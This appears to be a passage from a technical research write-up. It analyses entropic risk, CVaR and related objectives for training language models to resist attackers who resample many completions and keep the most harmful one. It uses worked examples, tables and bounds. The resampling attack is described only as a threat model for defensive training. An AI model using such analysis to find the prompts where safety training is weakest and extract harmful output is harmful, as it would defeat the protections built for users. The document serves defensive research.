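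Lowering an upper bound on E[M] doesn't always lower E[M]. The first inequality is loose when M varies a lot between attacks, and the second is loose when several draws are nearly as harmful as the worst.

The exact objective, E[M], weights completions differently. If no two completions tie, the probability that y is the most harmful of n draws is

n π(y | x) F(y)^(n−1),

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw is less harmful than y. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, state this for rewards, as the "worst-of-N" distribution. It reweights completions by rank, and no completion's weight can exceed n. Tilting reweights them by the size of the cost, with no such limit.

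The expected-maximum and entropic objectives also have different gradients. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient of the expected maximum of k rewards. Restated for harm and n draws, the result is that, apart from ties, the penalty on a completion is n times the average amount by which it would raise the maximum harm among n − 1 other draws. A completion that the attacker would almost always discard gets a penalty near zero. If a completion is far more harmful than all the others, its penalty grows in proportion to its harm, while the entropic penalty grows exponentially.

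Developers could train on the exact objective. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an unbiased estimator of its gradient, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) builds another by comparing group maxima with and without each response. Both estimators need at least as many completions per prompt as there are draws in the attack budget. Eight is manageable, but 1,000 takes a lot of compute. Entropic risk has no such minimum, but a gradient estimate from a handful of samples will be poor if harmful completions are rare.

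### Two Gaussian policies

If costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, tilting shifts the whole distribution up by βσ² without changing its width. The entropic risk is exactly μ + βσ²/2.

Suppose policy A's cost is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and policy B's cost is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. A has the lower expected cost. The entropic risk is β/2 for A and 0.5 + β/8 for B, so B has the lower entropic risk once β exceeds 4/3.

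The expected worst of an attacker's n draws is μ + σmₙ, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Choosing β to make the bound as tight as possible for each policy and budget gives μ + σ√(2 log n).

| Draws | Expected worst, A | Expected worst, B | Tightest bound, A | Tightest bound, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
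| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 2.15 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.75 | 3.03 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.12 | 3.72 | 2.36 |

A becomes the more dangerous policy at four draws, and at 1,000 draws the attacker's expected result is about 50% more harmful under A than under B. The bound for A at 1,000 draws is 3.72, about 15% above the true value of 3.24, which is close enough to rank these two policies correctly. At two or three draws, however, the bound favours B although A is safer.

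Such reversals don't depend on the normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one policy has an expected score of 6 and another has 5, but the expected maximum of two draws is 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. If the scores measured harm, the policy with the lower average would be worse against an attacker with two tries.

Even where the bound ranks policies correctly, the tilted distribution is more spread out than the harm from the attacker's worst draw. For policy A, setting β = 3.24 centres the tilted distribution on the expected worst of 1,000 draws, but its standard deviation is 1, compared with about 0.35 for the worst draw. Much of the entropic gradient therefore comes from completions that are far less or far more harmful than the worst draw is likely to be.

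### Heavy tails and capped scores

When C is normally distributed, E[exp(βC)] is finite for every β because the normal tail falls faster than any exponential grows. If C instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, E[exp(βC)] is infinite for every β of 1 or more. The bound still works for smaller β, and its tightest value for 1,000 draws is about 10.2, compared with a true expected maximum of 7.5.

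Entropic risk fails completely when the distribution of C is heavy-tailed, because it is infinite for every such policy and can't distinguish between them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(tc) P(C > c) grows without limit for every t > 0. This makes E[exp(βC)] infinite for every β > 0. The attacker's expected result may still be modest. For example, if P(C > c) = c^(−3) for c above 1, the expected worst of 1,000 draws is about 13.5.

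Weights that grow more slowly than an exponential keep the objective finite. For non-negative costs, replacing the exponential with a square gives E[M] ≤ √(n E[C²]), or about 55 in this example, which is loose but usable. CVaR, the mean cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, is also finite whenever the expected cost is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes a related change to ordinary reward training by replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. The optimal policy then reweights the reference model by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential.

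Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger. The larger model's scores also looked roughly normal on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. This is mildly reassuring for entropic risk, but the search concentrated on unusually high rewards. If a developer defines harm as negative reward, the low tail is the one that matters, and the scores on the chat model's text were skewed toward low rewards. This skew does not imply a heavy tail, but the low tail needs to be tested separately.

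Strictly speaking, no language model has heavy-tailed scores, because a finite context window allows only finitely many completions. Kwa and colleagues note this and treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Entropic risk is then finite but depends almost entirely on a few extreme completions, which a training run may never sample.

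A developer can remove the problem by capping the score, say at 1. The expected worst of n draws then can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if β is above log n (6.9 for 1,000 draws). Otherwise, its (log n)/β term is already at least 1. A cap also limits the weight of the worst completion to e^β times that of a harmless one, so the worst completion hardly affects the objective if its probability is far below e^(−β). Because the cap treats all higher scores as equal, a completion that could injure one person may count the same as one that could injure thousands.

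### What a unit of harm means

Doubling every cost has the same effect on the ranking of policies as doubling β. In the Gaussian example, it would lower the point at which B becomes the better policy under entropic risk from β = 4/3 to β = 2/3. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the developer has fixed the unit of harm. The unit also matters numerically. When Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict exponentiated returns in a simple pole-balancing task, the predictions nearly vanished at risk-averse settings and were orders of magnitude too large at risk-seeking ones.

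Rescaling costs unevenly can reverse the ranking of two policies, even at a fixed β. Suppose one policy always produces a completion of cost 0.4, while another produces cost 0 with probability 0.95 and cost 1 otherwise. At β = 3, their entropic risks are 0.40 and 0.22, so the second looks safer. Squaring every cost keeps all completions in the same order, but it lowers the first policy's risk to 0.16 and leaves the second's at 0.22. The first policy now looks safer, although an attacker choosing from any given set of completions would still pick the same one.

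Rescaling harm can also change which policy has the higher expected worst of n draws. The second policy's expected worst exceeds the first's from ten draws onward on the original scale, and from four onward on the squared scale. Rescaling does not affect the chance of drawing a completion above a fixed level of harm, provided the threshold is rescaled too.

Minimising E[exp(βC)] is the same as minimising the expected value of a new cost, exp(βC). Risk aversion therefore can't be separated from the choice of cost scale unless the cost is measured in units that have a meaning outside the objective. Howard and Matheson's decision-maker could use money, but a harm score usually comes from a model trained on comparisons, which don't provide such a unit.

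Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the logistic formula that developers use to fit such a model, a gap of one unit means people prefer the better completion with odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that these odds are a poor guide to how much better it is. People will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two gaps can come out equally large. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison per pair, too few to estimate the odds directly. Asking for ratings from 1 to 5 doesn't solve the problem, because the steps between ratings may not be equal.

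Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training algorithm using only comparisons can always find the most preferred model among those available, because comparisons don't show how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. This may be tolerable for ordinary reward training. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank completions correctly, so its scores can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several completions, but entropic risk also depends on the sizes of the differences between rewards, which such a transformation can change.

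*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that comparisons don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores, which can all shift up or down together, and that non-linear transformations are generally sensitive to such shifts. Entropic risk computed separately for each prompt shifts by the same amount as the scores, so its gradient doesn't change. But if a developer averages exp(βC) over all prompts, the shift changes how much weight each prompt gets. At β = 5, raising one prompt's scores by 1 multiplies its influence by 148, even though the shift is arbitrary.

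Better labels could make the scale more reliable. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these answers predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on comparisons. The first model had the advantage of being tested on the kind of label it was trained on, but the result suggests that people can report the size of a difference between responses with some consistency. However, what a user would pay for a better answer differs from the damage that a dangerous answer does to other people.

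A true measure of harm would also weaken one argument for the exponential. With willingness-to-pay labels, Whitfill and Slocum go back to optimising the plain average and prove that, with enough data, this selects the most preferred model. If C already measures how bad each outcome is, exponentiating it counts severity twice for someone who draws a single sample. The remaining reason to exponentiate is that the attacker samples repeatedly.

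Balashankar and colleagues avoid the question of units by replacing each completion's score with its rank among 100 completions drawn from the reference model for the same training prompt. Increasing transformations of the scores don't change these ranks. Using ranks also addresses a problem they found in their own reward model. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a single β would have implied different degrees of caution on different prompts.

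They then apply an exponential to the ranks. Against an attacker with four draws, they prefer exponential utility with β = 10, where the cost C runs from 0 for the least harmful rank to 1 for the most harmful. In their calculations, this did almost as well as a transformation optimised numerically for four draws. In training on harmlessness data, the rate at which the new model's worst response beat the old model's was up to 5% higher than with the best competing method.

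This is the best evidence here for using an exponential against resampling, but the exponential is applied to rank, and the measure of success also depends only on rank. Ranks from 100 samples also can't distinguish between completions that are more harmful than all 100, and an attacker's best result from 1,000 draws will usually be one of these. Because completions are ranked separately for each prompt, a rude reply to one prompt can receive the same penalty as weapon instructions in reply to another.

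## Exponential cost when harm is yes or no

Many safety judges return only a verdict, so the harm cost C of a completion is either 0 or 1. The exponential then takes two values, 1 for a harmless completion and e^β for a harmful one. On a prompt with harm rate q, its average is

E[exp(βC)] = (1 − q) + q e^β = 1 + q(e^β − 1).

The expected exponential cost is linear in the harm rate q. Exponential utility and entropic risk therefore rank policies on a single prompt by harm rate alone, whatever the value of β. Attack success at n also rises with q. A developer who cared about only one prompt, and could lower its harm rate without any tradeoff, would choose the same policy under all of these objectives.

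The value of β matters once lowering q involves a trade-off. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) analyzed a case of this for models trained to answer questions correctly. Their objective subtracts a KL penalty from *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k has the same formula as attack success at n, with correct answers in place of harmful ones. They proved that the best policy on each prompt is the one ordinary single-answer training would reach with a different KL weight.

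The argument carries over to any objective that depends on a prompt only through its harm rate. Let w(q) be the slope of the objective in q, and let q_ref be the reference model's harm rate. A policy at which the gradient vanishes satisfies

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q_ref/(1 − q_ref)) − w(q)/λ.

Only the ratio of w to λ appears, so on one prompt a smaller KL weight can have the same effect as a larger β. Both allow more drift from the reference model for the same reduction in harm.

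### Where the logarithm goes

With many prompts, a developer has to decide whether to take the logarithm before or after averaging over them. *Pooled* entropic risk averages the exponentials over all prompts and completions together and then takes one logarithm:

(1/β) log(1 + q̄(e^β − 1)),

where q̄ is the average harm rate. *Per-prompt* entropic risk takes a logarithm for each prompt and averages the results:

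E_x[(1/β) log(1 + q(x)(e^β − 1))].

The pooled version depends on the prompts only through q̄. For every value of β, it ranks models by average single-attempt harm, just as the risk-neutral objective does. Exponential utility without a logarithm has the same defect.

Models with the same average harm rate can differ widely under resampling, as the growth curves showed. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on pass@k in terms of average single-answer success. Applied to harm, these bounds mean that a model with an average harm rate of 1% can have an attack success rate anywhere between 1% and 99.996% at 1,000 attempts. Pooled entropic risk gives all such models the same score.

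The per-prompt and pooled objectives can differ by a single line of code. A training program usually divides each exp(βC) by an average of such terms. Averaging over completions of the same prompt, as Jiang and colleagues do, gives the per-prompt objective, while averaging over the whole batch gives the pooled one, which is risk-neutral training with a different step size.

For example, suppose one model has harm rates of 0.1 and 0 on two prompts, while another has a rate of 0.01 on both.

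| Measure | Harm rates 0.1 and 0 | Harm rates 0.01 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success at 1 attempt | 5% | 1% |
| Attack success at 1,000 attempts | 50% | almost 100% |
| Pooled entropic risk, β = 9.12 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Per-prompt entropic risk, β = 9.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The first model is more dangerous up to 68 attempts, and the second is more dangerous from 69 onward. Pooled entropic risk ranks the models as a single attempt does, while per-prompt entropic risk ranks them as 1,000 attempts do. The per-prompt ranking changes at β = log 801 (about 6.7), below which it also ranks the second model as safer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal between a Llama and a Qwen model after 1,000 samples per request.

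### An average over attack budgets

Per-prompt entropic risk responds to resampling because it is itself an average of attack success over many budgets. To see this, let a = 1 − e^(−β) and take a factor of e^β out of the logarithm's argument:

1 + q(e^β − 1) = e^β (1 − a(1 − q)).

The logarithm is then β + log(1 − a(1 − q)). The series log(1 − u) = −(u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …) turns the second term into minus the sum of a^n (1 − q)^n/n. The same series with u = a shows that β is the sum of a^n/n, because 1 − a = e^(−β). Putting the two sums together and dividing by β gives

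(1/β) log(1 + q(e^β − 1)) = Σ over n ≥ 1 of [a^n/(βn)] × [1 − (1 − q)^n].

The second bracket is attack success at n for independent draws. The first brackets are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over n, called the log-series distribution. Minimising per-prompt entropic risk therefore means minimising the success of an attacker whose budget n is drawn from this distribution.

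The probability of a budget n is roughly proportional to 1/n until n approaches e^β, where the factor a^n makes it fall faster, so each doubling of the budget up to that point gets about the same share of the probability. At β = 9.12, e^β is about 9,100, and the shares are as follows.

| Attack budget | Share of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 32% |
| 11 to 100 | 25% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 24% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 17% |
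| More than 10,000 | 2% |

The mean of the distribution is (e^β − 1)/β, or about 1,000 here, but the median is 54. A developer defending against a known budget still has to decide which feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the median, to match to that budget.

The identity also gives an upper bound on attack success. Attack success never falls as n grows, so per-prompt entropic risk is at least the attack success at n multiplied by the weight the average gives to budgets of n or more. At β = 9.12, budgets of 1,000 or more get 19% of the weight, so attack success at 1,000 is at most about 5.2 times the per-prompt entropic risk. Reducing that risk to 0.0019 would keep attack success at 1,000 below 1%. The general bound for graded costs, (log n)/β plus the entropic risk, is much looser. At this β and n = 1,000, it is at least about 76%, however safe the model is.

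The identity does not hold for graded costs, but a similar one does. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a graded reward as a family of yes-or-no events, one for each threshold the reward might exceed. For a harm cost C between 0 and 1, we can likewise replace q with the probability that C exceeds a threshold τ, then average the result over all thresholds. By the identity, this equals the expected worst cost in n draws, averaged over the log-series distribution of n. β now acts on probabilities, so its meaning no longer depends on the unit of harm, whereas it does when the exponential acts on C directly.

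### How much each prompt counts

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular training methods for right-or-wrong answers maximise the average, over prompts, of some increasing function of the success probability. The methods differ only in the function. Its slope is the weight that each prompt's gradient receives, so comparing objectives comes down to comparing weights. For harm, the weights on the gradient of q are

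- average harm: 1
- attack success at n: n(1 − q)^(n−1)
- per-prompt entropic risk: (e^β − 1)/(β(1 + q(e^β − 1)))

The table shows their values for n = 1,000 and β = 9.12. This β gives the last two almost the same weight on a perfectly safe prompt.

| Harm rate of the prompt | Average harm | Attack success at 1,000 | Per-prompt entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 905 | 524 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 368 | 99 |
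| 1% | 1 | 0.04 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 | almost 0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 | almost 0 | 0.2 |

Once q is well above 1/n, the weight for attack success at n falls exponentially, and a prompt with a 10% harm rate effectively drops out of training. The entropic weight falls only as 1/(βq). Jiang and colleagues note that, in training for correct answers, several methods that optimize pass@k directly give a prompt exactly zero weight once its accuracy among N sampled answers passes a threshold such as 1 − k/N, whereas the exponential objective keeps some gradient on such prompts. A defender who used those methods against harm, with n = 4 and 16 completions per prompt, would ignore any prompt with more than 12 harmful completions.

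These weights make the entropic objective look more uneven than it is. When q is small, its gradient is small too, because the model rarely produces the completions that contribute to it. Log-odds are a fairer scale because a network's outputs act on them more directly, and switching to them multiplies each weight by q(1 − q). *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same factor to explain why standard methods concentrate on prompts of intermediate difficulty. On this scale, training on average harm gives a prompt with a 50% harm rate 250 times the weight of one with a 0.1% rate. Per-prompt entropic risk at β = 9.12 weights prompts almost evenly, giving each one with a harm rate from 0.01% to 50% a weight between 0.05 and 0.11. Within most of that range, halving a prompt's harm rate lowers its entropic risk by about 0.07.

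Barakat and colleagues prove that an update that raises pass@k can lower pass@1 when the heavily weighted prompts are the ones whose improvement hurts the rest. The gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point the same way on any single prompt, but prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps one prompt can hurt another. The paper illustrates this result with mathematics and coding tasks.

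The equivalent for harm would be a model that becomes safer against 1,000 attempts but more harmful on the first, because training on nearly safe prompts has made its responses to unsafe ones worse. Training on different harmful requests may cause less interference than training on different mathematics problems, since a habit of refusing can carry over from one request to another. A developer could check for this problem by tracking single-attempt harm during training.

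### Maximum likelihood, CurveRL and the change of sign

Much of the recent work on prompt weights concerns correct answers, where the model's developer is the one who benefits from repeated sampling. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed maximising the average of log p instead of the average of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The logarithm has the expansion

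log p = −Σ over k ≥ 1 of (1 − p)^k/k,

so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of pass@k, each multiplied by 1/k. These are the log-series weights without the factor a^k that eventually cuts off large budgets.

Tajwar and colleagues' method needs only a small change to ordinary training. The program samples N answers and raises the log-probability of the correct ones, but divides the update by the number of correct answers instead of by N. If no answer is correct, it makes no update. They prove that, on average, this follows the gradient of the series cut off at k = N. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

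They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They compared maximum-likelihood training with GRPO, a widely used method that divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, maximum-likelihood training improved pass@k over both the original model and the GRPO-trained one. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO at test time.

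*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses entropic risk to join expected reward and maximum likelihood in one family of objectives. Its first proposition applies entropic risk to each prompt, with a reward in place of a cost and a positive, risk-seeking parameter. As the parameter tends to 0, the gradient becomes that of expected reward. As it tends to infinity, the gradient multiplied by the parameter becomes that of maximum likelihood. Sun and colleagues argue that no objective in this family is best for every purpose, because the choice reflects an attitude to risk.

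They argue that a weight that depends only on p can hardly distinguish between prompts when most success rates are bunched near 0 or near 1. Their own method, CurveRL, therefore compares each prompt's success rate with the rates recorded over the previous ten batches. It weights the prompt by f(p)/F(p), where F(p) is the share of recorded rates at or below p and f(p) is their density at p. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which the recorded rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

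On five mathematics benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Training method | Average pass@64, 1.7 billion parameters | Average pass@64, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6% | 43.7% |
| Maximum likelihood | 37.7% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 39.9% | 53.4% |

CurveRL and maximum likelihood had nearly the same single-answer accuracy (26.7% and 26.4% on the larger model). This is good evidence that prompt weights affect what a model can do over many samples, though only indirect evidence about entropic risk, which Sun and colleagues analysed but did not train on.

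A defender minimises the average of these functions instead of maximising it, which changes which prompts get the most weight as well as the direction of the update. The functions in this family are concave, so maximising their average favours evenness, and training on correct answers gives the most weight to the hardest problems, where the model does worst. Minimising the average favours unevenness, so the most weight goes to the prompts with the lowest harm rates, where the model already does best. A few very safe prompts then score better than moderate safety everywhere. Biroli's advice to prefer widely varying barriers follows from the same concavity.

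In the limit, this preference absurdly lets a model make up for failing on every other prompt by being perfectly safe on one, because log q falls without bound as q tends to 0. A finite β prevents this, because no prompt's entropic risk can fall below zero. Maximum likelihood, at the end of this family, is a sensible objective for someone who wants correct answers, but a defender needs to keep β finite.

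A developer might try to avoid the reversal by counting harmless completions as correct and running the published method unchanged. The objective then becomes the average of log(1 − q), with a weight of 1/(1 − q) on each prompt. For harm rates up to 10% this weight lies between 1 and 1.11, so the result is almost the same as training on average harm. The expansion shows why:

log(1 − q) = −(q + q²/2 + q³/3 + …),

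and q^k is the probability that all k completions are harmful, whereas the attacker needs only one. The exponential version contains a similar trap. With a reward of 1 for harmless completions, the formula of Jiang and colleagues gives the risk-averse objective only if its parameter is negative. Copying their positive values would make a safety objective more tolerant of rare failures.

### Prompts that already fail often

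Whether a defender should neglect requests with high harm rates depends on the attacker. If an attacker will try a request 1,000 times, cutting its harm rate from 10% to 5% achieves almost nothing, because the attack is practically certain to succeed either way. If every reduction in harm also makes the model somewhat less helpful, it makes sense to focus on requests where the model might withstand every attempt.

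But a small weight means only that a small improvement has little value. Suppose that the reference model has a harm rate of 10% on a prompt, that λ is 0.1, and that the objective is attack success at 1,000. The slope is so close to zero that the gradient condition at the start of this section holds at q = 0.1, and training leaves the harm rate unchanged, with an objective of about 1. A second solution lies very close to q = 0, but the gradient at q = 0.1 is too small to move training toward it. Removing all the harmful completions would give a KL divergence of −log 0.9, about 0.105, and so bring the objective down to about 0.01.

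Matrenok and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when maximising pass@k, so this difficulty arises only when minimising. Per-prompt entropic risk at β = 9.12 avoids it in this example because its weight of 1.1 at a 10% harm rate is enough to start the descent, and the weight grows as the harm rate falls.

Most people who ask a model something ask only once, and a 10% harm rate matters a great deal to them. The log-series average includes them, giving a budget of one an 11% share at β = 9.12, but attack success at 1,000 does not.

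The strongest case for attending to the worst prompts comes from attackers who can choose what to ask for. Someone who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers, and knows where the model is weakest, will go straight to the prompt with the highest harm rate. A defender can prepare for this by being risk-averse across prompts as well as across completions. Let ρ(x) be the entropic risk of prompt x, and apply a second exponential, with its own parameter γ, to the differences between prompts:

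(1/γ) log E_x[exp(γρ(x))].

Since exp(γρ(x)) = (1 + q(x)(e^β − 1))^(γ/β), the weight on each prompt's gradient is proportional to

(1 + q(x)(e^β − 1))^(γ/β − 1).

As γ tends to 0, the objective becomes per-prompt entropic risk, and a prompt's weight falls as its harm rate rises. At γ = β, the exponent is zero, so every prompt has the same weight and the objective is pooled entropic risk. Pooling therefore adds just enough risk aversion across prompts to cancel the extra weight that per-prompt entropic risk gives to safer prompts. When γ is greater than β, a prompt's weight rises with its harm rate. With β = 9.12, a prompt with a 10% harm rate has about a tenth of the weight of a prompt with a 1% harm rate when γ is close to 0, and about ten times its weight when γ = 2β.

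At γ = 2β, the model with harm rates of 0.1 and 0 scores 0.71 and the model with 0.01 on both prompts scores 0.50, so the first now looks worse. This ranking is correct at any number of attempts if the attacker can pick the weaker prompt, but wrong if the attacker needs an answer to a particular request, drawn at random from the two, and has 1,000 attempts.

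## What the objective guarantees against a changed distribution

An attacker who keeps the most harmful of n completions is sampling from a different distribution than the model's own. Under any changed distribution, the expected cost exceeds the model's entropic risk by at most 1/β times the KL divergence of that distribution from the model's. How much protection this gives depends on how far a real attacker can move the distribution.

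### A game against an opponent who pays for divergence

Let ν be any distribution over the completions of a prompt, and let E_ν be the average under it. The variational formula is

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)] = max over ν of { E_ν[C] − (1/β) KL(ν ‖ π) }.

It is one half of a duality that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). The proof uses the tilted distribution π_β = π exp(βC)/Z, where Z = E[exp(βC)]. Since log(π_β/π) = βC − log Z,

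KL(ν ‖ π_β) = KL(ν ‖ π) − β E_ν[C] + log Z.

Rearranging and dividing by β gives

(1/β) log Z = E_ν[C] − (1/β) KL(ν ‖ π) + (1/β) KL(ν ‖ π_β).

The last term is never negative, so the other two terms on the right add up to at most the entropic risk. Their sum equals the entropic risk when the last term is zero, which happens only if ν is the tilted distribution.

The formula describes a game in which the developer chooses π and an opponent then replaces it with ν to raise the expected cost, subject to a penalty of 1/β for each unit of KL divergence from π. A small β makes the penalty so large that the opponent barely changes the model, while a very large β lets the opponent put nearly all the probability on the worst completion.

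Take the earlier model whose completions have cost 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At β = 5, the opponent's best change to these probabilities raises the expected cost from 0.055 to 0.584. This change has a KL divergence of 1.67, which is divided by β to give a penalty of 0.334. Subtracting the penalty from the new expected cost gives the entropic risk, 0.249.

Dropping the last term of the rearranged equation gives the guarantee:

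E_ν[C] ≤ entropic risk + (1/β) KL(ν ‖ π), for every ν.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the same duality within a single response. Its KL version allows for changes in the weights of different spans of text, which produces an entropic objective that emphasises the spans with the highest loss. The method is meant to make mathematical reasoning steadier when the wording or symbols of a problem change.

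### Robust control and doubt about the model

Control theorists wanted this guarantee because their models of physical systems are always somewhat wrong. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control*, treat π as the design model, which an engineer uses to choose a controller, and ν as the true system. The bound limits the ordinary expected cost on the true system in terms of two quantities: the risk-sensitive cost, which the engineer can compute from the design model, and a measure of how much the model and the true system differ. They find it perhaps surprising that such a criterion leads to robust controllers, since it depends on very improbable events.

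The main result of Dupuis and colleagues concerns two systems that feed into each other. Each has a gain, which limits how much the power of its output can grow with the power of the disturbance entering it. If the product of the gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks on each trip around the loop, and disturbances of finite power can't make any signal in the loop grow without limit. This extends the small-gain theorem, a standard tool of robust control, to noisy systems. A finite risk-sensitive cost ensures that a system has such a gain, and stronger risk aversion corresponds to a smaller gain. Dupuis and colleagues use the theorem to show that a controller can keep a system stable even if the design model has the wrong dynamics, provided that the error grows slowly enough with the state. A model that answers one prompt once has no feedback loop, so only the bound applies to it.

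Economists use the same mathematics to describe doubt about a model. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002), a decision-maker has one model of the economy but fears that a nearby model generates the data, and so plans against a "malevolent nature" that chooses the worst alternative. This choice can be restricted either by a penalty on relative entropy, as in the variational formula, or by a fixed limit on it. The two versions imply different preferences between plans, but with a suitable penalty and limit they lead to the same decisions. Hansen and colleagues also point out that the decision-maker may behave this way because they distrust the model, or because they trust it fully and dislike risk.

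A language-model developer has little reason to doubt the model's output distribution, at least for a fixed prompt, because the developer can compute π(y | x) exactly for any completion. The developer is uncertain about which completions people will keep and use.

### How far n draws can move the distribution

Suppose that no two completions have the same cost and that each one is individually improbable. Rank completions from least to most harmful on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The highest of n ranks has density n u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

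∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For 1,000 draws, the formula gives 5.91. Researchers had long used it as the exact divergence of the best-of-n distribution, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the upper bound under weaker assumptions that allow several completions to have the same score.

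The guarantee therefore covers an attacker with n draws:

expected worst cost ≤ entropic risk + (1/β)(log n − (n − 1)/n).

This is the earlier bound on the worst of n draws, with the extra term (n − 1)/n subtracted from log n. For normally distributed costs, choosing the best β turns the right-hand side into μ + σ√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)), the same expression that Mroueh derives for rewards. In the earlier comparison of two Gaussian policies, the bound for policy A at 1,000 draws falls from 3.72 to 3.44, closer to the true value of 3.24. The old bound also ranked the policies wrongly at two and three draws. The new bound correctly ranks A as safer, giving 0.62 for A and 0.81 for B at two draws, and 0.93 and 0.96 at three.

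The attacker can keep a completion y only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most nπ(y | x). So under any rule for selecting one of the n draws, the density ratio ν/π is at most n, and the KL divergence, as an average of log(ν/π), is at most log n. These bounds hold even if the attacker disagrees with the developer about what is harmful, uses a private scoring model, or stops as soon as something useful appears.

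### CVaR and the limit on the density ratio

The limit on the density ratio is stronger than the limit on the KL divergence. Many distributions within log n of the model in KL divergence give some completions far more than n times their original probability, which no attacker with n draws can do.

Suppose that the opponent can choose any ν with ν/π ≤ n. The best strategy is to give the most harmful completions n times their original probability until none is left to assign. This happens once the worst 1/n of the original distribution has received all of it. The opponent's expected cost is then the mean cost of the worst 1/n of outcomes, which is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level 1/n:

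CVaR at level 1/n = max of E_ν[C] over all ν with ν/π ≤ n.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives this dual form for returns, where the lower tail is the bad one, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives it for costs. Both use it as the standard way to express CVaR as a worst case. Since the best-of-n distribution satisfies the limit, the attacker's expected result is at most the CVaR at level 1/n.

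This bound is never far from the truth. For a yes-or-no cost, CVaR at level 1/n is nq, or 1 if nq is greater than 1, while the true attack success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The ratio between them is largest at q = 1/n, where CVaR is 1 and attack success is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A non-negative graded cost is the sum of its yes-or-no events over all thresholds, so the same comparison holds there:

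0.63 × CVaR ≤ expected worst of n draws ≤ CVaR.

The guarantee requires no condition on the tail. For the earlier heavy-tailed cost with P(C > c) = c^(−3), CVaR at level 1/1,000 is 15, and the true expected worst cost is about 13.5. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have almost no KL divergence from the base model but an arbitrarily high expected reward-model score. If high scores represent harm, an opponent limited to almost no KL divergence can still cause arbitrarily high expected harm, whereas one with a limit on the density ratio can't.

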